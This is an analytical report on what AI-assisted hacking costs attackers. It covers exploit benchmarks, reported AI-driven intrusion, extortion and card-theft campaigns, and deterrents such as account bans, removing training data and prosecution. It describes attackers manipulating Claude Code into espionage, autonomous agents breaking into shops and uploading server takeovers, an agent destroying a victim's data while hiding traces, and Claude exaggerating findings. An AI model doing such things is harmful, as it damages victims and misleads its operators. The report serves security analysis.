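The same problem affects the dispute over whether ordinary models can do what Mythos Preview did. After Anthropic's announcement, other researchers found some of the same flaws with open-weight models. Xint's *The Frontier Isn't the Model* objected that those tests did not reflect real conditions, although it also argued that public models could find the flaws with suitable software around them. APNIC (2026), the Asia-Pacific internet registry, published stronger evidence on its blog. A researcher there repeated Anthropic's findings with older Claude models and GLM-5.1, then used such models to find new zero-days in widely used software. Nobody could have pointed the models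 to these flaws, because they were still unknown.

Publication adds another selection effect, because cheap successes are more newsworthy than cheap failures. Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026) describes a flaw that AI found in WordPress, the website software. The $25 figure, like the $50 for OpenBSD, is of little use for planning a search without knowing how many similar searches found nothing.

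### Whether cheap discovery makes exploits cheap

Vlcek, who writes for the security company AISLE, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that valuable exploits will not get cheaper even if AI makes flaws cheaper to find. In Vlcek's account, buyers pay for an exploit because few other people have it. When everyone uses the same public models to look for flaws, they all find the same ones, and defenders soon fix them. The flaws that public models miss stay scarce, and a better model only changes which flaws those are.

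Vlcek cites as evidence the prices that brokers pay for exploits, which they resell. The highest price rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019. It is now $7 million to $9 million, for an exploit that takes over a modern smartphone without its owner doing anything.

These prices show that AI has not yet made the best exploits cheap. But they rose by about 19% a year between 2016 and 2019, before language models could do this work, and by 16% to 20% a year since, so there is no sign that AI has made these exploits more valuable. Stronger phone defenses or more buyers could explain the whole rise. The highest price is also not evidence about ordinary exploits. *What Is a Bug Worth?* distinguishes seven kinds of buyer, including state-run programs that collect large numbers of cheap flaws to use against unpatched computers.

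An exploit for Chrome sells for about $3 million, while Mythos Preview's V8 exploits cost about $1,400 each. The two are very different products, because the V8 exploits used patched flaws and did not take over the whole computer. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Exploit Chrome V8 with High Success Rate* (2026) cites Brumley as saying that AI models exploited V8 in 73% of cases but never went on to control the machine. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has broken out of a browser's defenses to do this at least once, so going from a V8 exploit to control of the machine is possible but probably still difficult.

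Bounties offer another test of AISLE's argument. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw of the kind in ExploitBench. If an exploit costs $1,400 to produce, a researcher with no competitors makes a good return. If eight equally fast teams use the same model, each can expect only $1,250 per flaw, which is $150 less than it spends. The BountyBench results are consistent with this, since the best agent's finds were worth $744 on average when the largest bounty was over $30,000.

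There is also some evidence that different models succeed on the same flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 ExploitGym flaws, and Mythos Preview exploited 91 of those, although both models had been given the same flaws to work on. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found. But Vlcek, of AISLE, says that different tools searching the same code report almost entirely different flaws. AISLE sells such a tool, so it benefits if customers believe that public models are not enough.

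AISLE's argument is more convincing about market prices than about harm. A broker will pay little for a flaw that everyone can find, but a criminal can still use it against anyone who has not installed the patch.

### What attackers have done

Cheap exploits for patched flaws should shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks, which has often been weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. In their own test, Mythos Preview worked fast enough to finish all eight Windows exploits before any computer on a typical company's update schedule would have received the patch.

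The WordPress case fits this forecast. Pixee reports that attackers had a working exploit 72 hours after the July 17, 2026 patch. But some attackers were fast even before AI could help them, and nine of the 25 flaws in Mandiant's analysis took less than a month to exploit. WordPress's code is also public, which makes a patch easier to study, and reports of a $500,000 flaw may have attracted more attackers than usual. An analyst would need to compare many similar flaws from before and after 2026 to show that AI has shortened the delay between patch and exploit.

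Microsoft's ratings could provide a sharper test. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14. If attackers are using similar models, they should start exploiting more of the flaws that Microsoft gives these low ratings.

Zero-days are harder to count, because the total includes only those that defenders catch. It can rise because defenders have become better at spotting attacks, or fall because AI has helped developers fix flaws before attackers use them. ThreatCluster reports that Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in two versions of Chrome with AI's help. Those fixes may have removed zero-days that some attackers held. The count could therefore stay flat even if AI were helping both attackers and defenders.

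Investigators have rarely identified exploits that AI helped to build. According to the security company cside, Google reported on May 11, 2026 that it had for the first time seen an attacker use a zero-day exploit that it believed an AI model had helped to build. The exploit bypassed the second login check on an administration tool. Google had high confidence, based on the code, that AI was involved, but outsiders can't check this because Google named neither the attacker nor the tool. Attackers can also rewrite AI-written code to hide its origin, so one identified case is a poor guide to how common such exploits are.

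A rise in attacks on known flaws would be ambiguous too, because many more flaws are now known. Even attackers without AI would have more patches to study and more unpatched computers to choose from. According to Epoch AI, notable organizations disclosed about 2,500 severe flaws in July 2026, surpassing the record set in June. Most of the evidence also comes from a period when few attackers had access to a model as strong as Mythos Preview. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected such models to become widely available between November 2026 and May 2027.

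## Network intrusion and extortion: test results against reported campaigns

An exploit gets an attacker into one machine, but to steal an organization's data or hold it to ransom, the attacker usually has to collect passwords, move to other computers, find something valuable and copy it before anyone intervenes. Since 2025, AI companies and security firms have published accounts of intrusions in which AI agents did much of this work, so analysts can compare estimates with real attacks. In one case, investigators recovered a record of the attacker's AI spending.

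### Pricing an attack phase by phase

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method for estimating how much a new model lowers the cost of attacks. They compare it to measuring inflation, which statisticians do by repeatedly pricing a basket of typical goods. DeepMind proposes to do the same with a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks.

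The researchers chose seven types of attack after analyzing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of past incidents. The types were phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, attacks on previously unknown flaws, and two common attacks on websites. The researchers then divided attacks into seven phases and looked for the expensive phases, where help from AI would matter most.

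For part of the evidence, ten Google security experts estimated the work needed to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as the 2017 WannaCry outbreak. They assumed that a Google expert of average skill would do the work without AI. The researchers called a phase of an attack a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks where it took at least 10% |
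|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponization | Builds the attack software | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3% | 2 of 13 |
| Command and control | Directs the infected machines | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, locks or destroys data | 18% | 5 of 13 |

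If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the average attack would cost 36% less. If reconnaissance were free too, the saving would be 55%. Even if the four most expensive phases cost nothing, the attack would still cost about 17% of the original price. AI would have to help with nearly every phase to make these attacks ten times cheaper.

The shares are more useful than the paper's dollar figures. The last phase cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The researchers also priced labor at $500,000 a year, about 45 times the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used for phishing. The wage doesn't affect the shares, which come from estimates of working days. However, only one or two experts made the initial estimate for each attack, and the 13 attacks stood out for the harm they did or could have done. The shares may be quite different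 for a thief who breaks into online shops.

The researchers also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, then a recent Google model, on 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It could run up to 30 commands on each challenge. It solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hardest. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting flaws, with about 6%. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed.

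Those scores are out of date, because by autumn 2026 agents were working on a single website for most of a day. The paper reports how many challenges the model solved and identifies the phases where costs might fall, but it does not estimate how much money an attacker would save, which is the calculation it proposed.

### Whether help with one step is enough

*The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, by the Golden Gate Institute, argues that automating part of an attack may add few successful attacks. An attacker who can write more scam emails still has to find good targets, use the stolen passwords and launder the money. Each extra attempt also gives defenders another chance to notice and block the method. One expert on the institute's panel said that when a cheap exploit appears, ransomware groups use up the vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks, and then there is a lull.

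The institute therefore expects the largest effect once AI helps with all the steps that hold attackers back. But it says AI could matter sooner if it makes each attack more likely to succeed, or if it gives advanced skills to people who don't fear retaliation.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* puts more weight on AI that helps with only part of an attack. Skilled attackers are scarce and choose valuable targets, so a software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from them even if its defenses are poor. If AI speeds up the steps that need an expert, the same experts can attack many more companies, even if a person still directs the operation.

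Both arguments can be true of the same gang. Suppose its only expert works 2,000 hours a year and spends 40 hours on each intrusion, so the gang manages 50 a year. If AI halves the expert's time on each intrusion, the gang can manage 100. But if its negotiators can handle only 60 victims a year, it will collect at most 60 ransoms, which is still 20% more than the original 50.

Real cases suggest that the bottleneck depends on the attacker. The security group Unit 42 describes a hacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to find targets and launch attacks without human help, but the confirmed break-ins came from manual exploitation. AI had made finding targets cheaper, but a person still had to do the skilled part.

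By contrast, a beginner in Ethiopia broke into 14 organizations using agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. The agents studied the targets, wrote the exploits and collected the data. This supports Irregular's argument, since the agents supplied skill the beginner lacked. But the beginner also left logs that revealed their identity and location, so the agents had not supplied the skill of staying hidden.

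### A 32-step attack on a test network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An AI agent must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. The steps include scanning the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs function. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the results, describes five runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens each. The agents had standard hacking tools and condensed their earlier work so they could keep going.

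The original results come from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026), which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. The best single run completed 22 steps.

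Agents kept getting further as the token budget grew, but ten times the tokens produced at most 59% more steps, so the average cost of a step rose at least sixfold. The extra steps may be worth nothing to a thief who wants the database, because the agent reaches it only at the end of the attack.

In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The price of a run depends on the model and on providers' discounts for text an agent has already read. At an average of $1 to $10 per million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens costs $100 to $1,000. With three successes in ten, each completed attack would cost about $330 to $3,300.

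Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the same attack, which would cost about $870 at the $62 an hour that Heiding and colleagues assumed for an engineer. The model was therefore not clearly cheaper than an expert on this test, but an attacker can run a hundred copies of a model much more easily than hire a hundred experts.

A real attack would probably cost more, because nobody watches the test network for intruders or disconnects infected machines, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. Suppose a real defender has a 2% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. An attacker who would otherwise complete all 32 steps then succeeds 52% of the time, which nearly doubles the cost per success. If the chance is 5% a step, the attacker succeeds 19% of the time and the cost rises about fivefold.

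An attacker who wants to avoid alarms may also have to work more slowly and give up the easiest methods. With each failure, the attacker can lose servers or stolen accounts that took time to obtain. The designers of the test network also built in a route to the database, whereas an attacker can spend days on a real network that has no usable route.

Attackers can choose their victims, an advantage the test leaves out. An attacker who tries a thousand organizations needs only some of them to have weak defenses.

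### Tailored ransom demands

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack at least 17 organizations in about a month. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting it with ransomware. Anthropic said AI had let one person do the work of a team, but it did not estimate how much of that work the person still did.

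The demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid, but the attacks could have been profitable even if few victims did. If each intrusion cost $1,000 in tokens and labor, one payment of $75,000 would cover 75 intrusions.

The case confirms part of Carlini and colleagues' forecast, made three months earlier, that criminals would use models to read stolen files and tailor their demands. Claude analyzed the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand and wrote threats aimed at each organization. This happened much sooner than the paper's cautious cost estimates might have suggested.

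Carlini and colleagues expected AI to make it worthwhile to blackmail people one at a time, including those who would pay only small sums. In the case Anthropic reported, the victims were organizations and the smallest known demand was $75,000, enough to justify a human extortionist spending several days reading a victim's files. The case shows that tailored demands had become practical, but not that they had become profitable against small victims. The evidence also came only from Anthropic, which did not name the victims, so outsiders could not check it with them.

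AI helped a later group less. In August 2026, the Israeli security firm Gambit reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organizations. According to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, many of Cursor's commands failed until the hackers refined their instructions. Gambit's head of threat intelligence, Eyal Sela, guessed that AI had made the group "30, 40, 50 percent faster".

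Working 30% to 50% faster reduces the labor per intrusion by 23% to 33%. That saving is useful to a gang, but much too small to make a new class of victims worth attacking. Faster work also doesn't make victims pay. Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal (2026), found at least one of the companies, a title insurer in Louisiana, on the group's leak site. Extortionists typically name a company on such a site after failing to get a ransom.

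### Espionage with little human help

Three months after the extortion report, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies. Anthropic said a small number of the attempts succeeded.

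It also estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. But the hackers had built the software that directed Claude, chosen the targets and approved the riskier steps, and these tasks need more skill than scanning a network. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. If the remaining 10% to 20% of the work took the most skilled people, it could have made up most of the labor cost.

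Some outside security researchers doubted the account, objecting that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could use to look for the same intruders. No public figure exists for what the campaign cost. Its proceeds would also be hard to price, because a state may value stolen information that it could never sell.

The victim partly confirmed the next major case. In August 2026, the Israeli company Dream said a team of AI agents had stolen passwords and other data from an unnamed government in Asia. A day later, Taiwan's digital ministry said an AI-driven campaign had targeted it, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

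The attack came in 12 waves over four days. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says the agents started from one government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. They then moved on to the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and some of the government's IT suppliers. This attack resembles the 32-step test more than a break-in at a single website does, because the agents had to use access to one system to reach others. It also took place on a network with defenders, and the ministry says its monitoring units spotted unusual activity in July.

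Other details are less certain. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes "minimal human steering", but this appears to be the judgment of Dream, a company with an interest in describing its discovery as the first of its kind. Tenable dates the attack to July 1 to 4, while Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies* cites the ministry as saying it began on July 20. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that researchers suspected a link to China because messages connected with the attack were in simplified Chinese. The ministry's statement did not mention China.

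Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SC Media that the Taiwan case was only the first such attack anyone had heard about. He argued that the cost of a capable intrusion had collapsed while the cost of defending an organization had not changed. That may be right, but confirming it from the Taiwan case would require a figure for what the attackers spent.

### Online shops at $25 or $50 each

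Two investigations of attacks on online shops came much closer to measuring costs. In the first, Gambit recovered a card thief's server. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes three free AI tools found on it. Strix searched for flaws, Cairn broke in, and Hermes directed the campaign. The thief launched 105 attacks between September 10 and 15, 2026, and compromised at least 27 companies. The campaign had been running since July and took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies.

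In one attack, an agent working without help exploited a login form to extract information from a database, found the one-time codes that protected the administrator's account, and logged in. It then uploaded a program through a form meant for images and took full control of the server. It also found the password for the company blog's database on a shared drive and used it to take over the blog.

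The $25 in the title is the average cost of a completed scan, whether or not the scan led to anything. The thief's own records give $25.46 across 101 scans. A rough cost per successful break-in has to start from the total bill. The thief had spent $7,006 by August 25 and, by Sela's estimate, $12,000 to $18,000 by mid-September, which implies $240 to $520 a day over those three weeks. Six days at that rate cost $1,400 to $3,100, or about $50 to $120 for each of the 27 companies.

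The thief also typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes, such as "read the vulnerability report and start". If each prompt took five minutes, including reading the results, the thief worked for about 163 hours. That time would cost about $890 at the average Russian wage or $10,000 at the engineer's rate of $62 an hour. Human labor could therefore have added between 5% and 84% to the AI bill.

*Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes the second investigation, in which the security company NorForge reportedly found more than 20 Cairn control panels that hackers had apparently left open to the internet. The busiest hacker appears in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), and in a Fortune article, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). Starting on September 25, this hacker's agents tried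 to break into more than 1,200 websites within about three weeks and succeeded at more than 100.

Fagerland estimated that the hacker used about $5,000 of tokens, or $50 per success. At a success rate of around 8%, that is about $4 per attempt, close to the $5 per project in Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). The hacker described the preferred methods in fewer than 100 Chinese characters and then did almost nothing. A successful intrusion typically took the agents about 23 hours.

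Paying people the average Russian wage to spend 23 hours on each of 1,200 sites would cost about $151,000, or $1,500 per success. A human might give up on a hopeless site sooner, but someone with the necessary skill would earn more than the average wage. Nearly all of the saving comes from replacing human labor.

The $50 bought access to a website, which often isn't closely connected to a company's internal network. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no sign that the intruder had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacked site was separate and held only product support information. The affected site at the engine maker Cummins belonged to an outside supplier. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker had taken.

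The two campaigns may not be independent evidence. Both operators wrote in Chinese, used Cairn and attacked online shops, and the second campaign began three days after Gambit published its report. The same person could have started again with new servers.

ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports an even lower price, $3 a target, for a November campaign that the security company SOCRadar discovered. The thief aimed Strix at 26 payment and affiliate companies and took card data from three payment processors. The AI bill for all 26 targets comes to $78, or $26 for each company that lost cards. However, SOCRadar thinks that Cairn did the stealing, and the $3 may cover only the search with Strix.

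A claim that a professional attack costs $27 also circulated in late 2026. It goes back at least to a December 1 blog post from the training company CyberEd, *Атака с ИИ за 27 долларов* ("An AI attack for 27 dollars"), published by Antipov. The post gives $27 as the price of an AI model subscription and does not describe any attack that cost this much. The figure is close to Gambit's $25, but that is a cost per scan. A subscription could cover several attacks or run out before the first one succeeds, so the $27 should not count as an estimate of what an attack costs.

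| Published figure | What it covers | AI cost per company breached |
|---|---|---|
| $25 (Gambit) | One completed scan | about $50 to $120 |
| $50 (NorForge) | One breached website, including the cost of failures | about $50 |
| $3 (SOCRadar) | One target | about $26, if the $3 covers the whole attack |
| $27 (CyberEd) | One model subscription | not measured |

### From access to money

These prices exclude the cost of turning the access into money. The thief in Gambit's report would recover even an $18,000 AI bill by selling 600,000 cards at three cents each, so token prices hardly affect whether such a theft is worth trying. The number of cards the thief can sell before banks cancel them matters more. SOCRadar had not seen the 737,793 stolen cards it reported for sale, although the thief had arranged them in a format that card-selling sites use. More than 330,000 had already expired.

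The hacker in NorForge's report had to wait longer to make money. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports*, the agents left tools on the websites that would let the hacker return later and steal customers' card details. The hacker had therefore spent the $5,000 before earning anything from those cards, and would earn nothing from a shop that found the tools in time.

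An attack on OpenCode, an AI coding service, seems to have paid off much sooner. Forlini reports that the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. At $50 per break-in, $1,700 would pay for 34 attempts on the scale of a successful website attack.

The damage can also be much greater than the attacker's gain. In at least one of the card thefts that Gambit investigated, an agent destroyed the victim's data while trying to remove traces of the attack. The thief earned nothing from this, so a calculation based on stolen cards would omit the lost data. An estimate of expected harm has to include such accidents, which may become more common if attackers run agents on hundreds of targets without watching them.

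It is harder to tell whether lower costs have led to more attacks. Arghire's *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (2026) reports that at least three hackers or groups used Cairn to gain lasting access or steal money. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an AI-written summary, says researchers found that Chinese hackers had more than doubled their attack volume with DeepSeek's help. Lower costs might produce such an increase, but the record number of flaws disclosed in 2026 could also explain part of it.

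Counts like these also depend on which attackers make mistakes. NorForge and SOCRadar found their cases because the hackers had left control panels or servers open to the internet. More careful criminals could be using the same tools at the same prices without appearing in any report. Published cases also leave out many failures, as with software flaws, so break-ins look cheaper than they are.

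## The price of being caught: bans, monitoring and prosecution

An attacker who is detected can lose an account, a few days' work, the servers and stolen passwords used in the attack, or their freedom. The break-even formula includes all of these losses in D, the detection risk per attempt. But the same punishment hurts some attackers far more than others, so a single figure for D can't show who will give up.

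Suppose that each break-in carries a 10% chance that an AI provider bans the attacker's account and a 0.3% chance of two years in prison, and that replacing the account costs $200 and delays the attacker by a day. The table shows how much each risk adds to the cost of a break-in for three attackers.

| Attacker | Value of a day | Cost of prison | Ban risk per break-in | Prison risk per break-in |
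|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid programmer | $400 | $300,000 | $60 | $900 |
| Person on an average Russian wage, within reach of the police | $44 | $60,000 | $24 | $180 |
| The same person in a country that will not arrest them | $44 | $60,000 | $24 | $0 |

Prison is a much greater threat to the programmer than a ban, but an attacker beyond the reach of the police risks only the ban. An expected loss of $24 per break-in would add about half to the cost of attacking a website that costs $50 to break into. It would hardly matter to an extortionist who expects thousands of dollars from each victim and would still profit if every break-in ended in a ban.

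The table probably exaggerates how much prison deters people, because a sentence may begin years after the break-in, while a ban can come within days. For a programmer who wants a 20% yearly return, a sentence that starts in two years adds $625 to the cost of each break-in instead of $900.

State-backed spies may not care about the price of an account or about foreign police. Exposure can still hurt them, because Anthropic shares technical traces of the attackers it finds with companies and governments, which can then look for the same attackers elsewhere.

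### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

To estimate the risk of a ban, an analyst needs to know whom providers catch. Guru, Moix and Klein (*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques.

They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. They added these rather than multiplying them because multiplication would give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. Adding makes sense for a team deciding whom to investigate. But the score is not an estimate of expected harm, and a user who scores 80 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one who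 scores 40.

Most of the users wanted help with preparation, such as the 560 who used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and Guru and colleagues found no stronger marker of a dangerous user. Part of this link is probably built into the score, since a model that works inside a victim's network contributes more to the harm than one that only writes code beforehand.

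The number of techniques a user used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores between users. The state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users had about as many, and several low-risk users had more. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out a chain of steps and choose the next one.

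The typical user in the study had 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues say that five years ago this might have pointed to a well-funded, mature operation. Back then somebody had to learn each technique, but an agent can now supply techniques its user never learned. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers give no correlation from before agents, so it isn't clear how much the signal has weakened.

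The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were moving on to riskier work, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. Better detection alone could explain the whole rise if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching the riskier malicious users, relative to the rest.

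Guru and colleagues selected the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because there was enough detail to classify them, so the accounts are not a random sample of attackers. The sample also leaves out attackers Anthropic failed to notice and those who used only other models.

The most important missing number for a cost estimate is how many malicious users Anthropic never caught. If the 832 bans were the only ones, a malicious user had an 80% chance of being banned if 208 others escaped notice, but a 10% chance if about 7,500 did. The study also omits how long the users were active before their bans. A ban costs the attacker far less if it comes after the data has been stolen than if it stops the theft.

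### Switching to an open-weight model

Open-weight models limit what a ban can cost an attacker, as they do in Musser's estimates for propaganda. If an open-weight model can do the job, a ban costs the attacker at most the expense of switching plus whatever they lose by using a less capable model.

The less capable model may also be cheaper to run. AISI, the UK institute that built the 32-step test network, compares prices for long simulated network attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. If tokens are the attacker's only cost, GLM-5.2 costs less per success than Opus 4.6 as long as it succeeds more than about 54% as often. If each attempt also needs $40 of human checking, that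 threshold rises to about 69%.

On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so a ban from Claude would do little to stop an attacker who needs only that kind of work. In a longer attack, a banned attacker could lose everything the attack would have gained. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so a thief who needed the database at the end would get nothing.

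How long a ban keeps an ability from attackers depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, which people can use only through their developers. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. The best open-weight model it had tested was GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Other estimates are similar. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months. Epoch AI published its October estimate a week before the Chinese company Moonshot announced a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Moonshot model matched a Claude model from June on three new test networks,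 which implies a lag of four to five months.

The lag in general ability may be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated it at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a lag in months doesn't measure how much ability an attacker would give up by using an open-weight model. AISI's July estimate compared GLM-5.2 with models from before the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking.

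*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as an admission that nobody can now limit powerful hacking models to well-meaning users. This is probably right about any ability that closed models have had for a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A provider's ban could not prevent someone from using an open-weight model this way.

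For newer abilities, restrictions still give defenders several months to fix flaws and strengthen their networks. The 832 accounts also suggest that many attackers prefer a commercial model even when free ones exist. Some may not have expected a ban, but an attacker who returns after one must think the model is worth at least the cost of replacing the account.

### Removing hacking data from training

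Developers of open-weight models can't ban anyone from using a copy on someone else's machine. They can try to make the model worse at hacking before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot said it did not want open-weight models to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking.

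The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defenses enabled. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working exploit. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. If attempts cost the same, the lower success rate makes a successful exploit about 12% more expensive.

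An attacker could also switch to another open-weight model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If the two models cost the same to run, switching to DeepSeek's halves the extra cost to about 6%. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%, so the gain between versions was several times larger than the loss from removing data.

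Even the 9.5-point reduction is uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test may have had as few as 21 tasks. In that case, the removals lowered the model's score by just two tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

### Arrests and prosecutions

The 0.3% chance of prison in the example comes from a 2018 estimate by the American think tank Third Way that about three in every 1,000 cyber incidents reported to the FBI led to an arrest. Allowing for incidents that victims never report, Third Way thought the rate might be closer to 0.05%. The example therefore assumes a higher chance of prison than the evidence supports, because it treats every arrest as a prison sentence.

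These figures are old, and they are rates per incident rather than per hacker, so the risk adds up for someone who attacks many victims. If each break-in independently carries a 0.3% chance of arrest, a hacker who commits 90 has about a 24% chance of being arrested. At 0.05% per break-in, the chance is about 4%.

A case from South Korea involved about that many break-ins. In October 2026, police in Seoul announced they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal records from more than 90 organizations since September 2025. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group demanded a total of $272,000 from 38 of the organizations. The average demand was about $7,200, roughly a tenth of the smallest known demand in the 2025 extortion campaign that used Claude Code.

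If every victim had paid, each suspect's share would have been about $39,000 for 13 months of crime. With a 24% chance of arrest, the expected cost of prison is $72,000 for the well-paid programmer in the example, which is more than that share. For the person on a Russian wage, it is about $14,000, which leaves a profit before other costs.

The alleged ringleader began using an AI coding agent and an automated hacking tool in late August, according to 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* ("South Korea's first AI-assisted hacking case"). He then broke into 60 companies in 44 days, after the group had managed about 30 break-ins in the previous year. That is about 16 times as many per month. Most evidence about AI and crime lacks this kind of before-and-after comparison of the same group. However, the report doesn't say whether he spent more time hacking or chose easier targets in those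 weeks. He was also experienced, having spent three years carrying out simulated attacks for a security company.

Hackers who attack faster also risk arrest sooner. If each break-in carries a 0.3% chance of arrest, a hacker who commits 30 over a year has about a 9% chance of being arrested in that time, while one who commits 60 in six weeks has about a 16% chance. Cheap AI can therefore lower the cost of each break-in while making the hacker's arrest more likely. But victims have to report the crimes first, and only 15 organizations had done so when the police announced the case.

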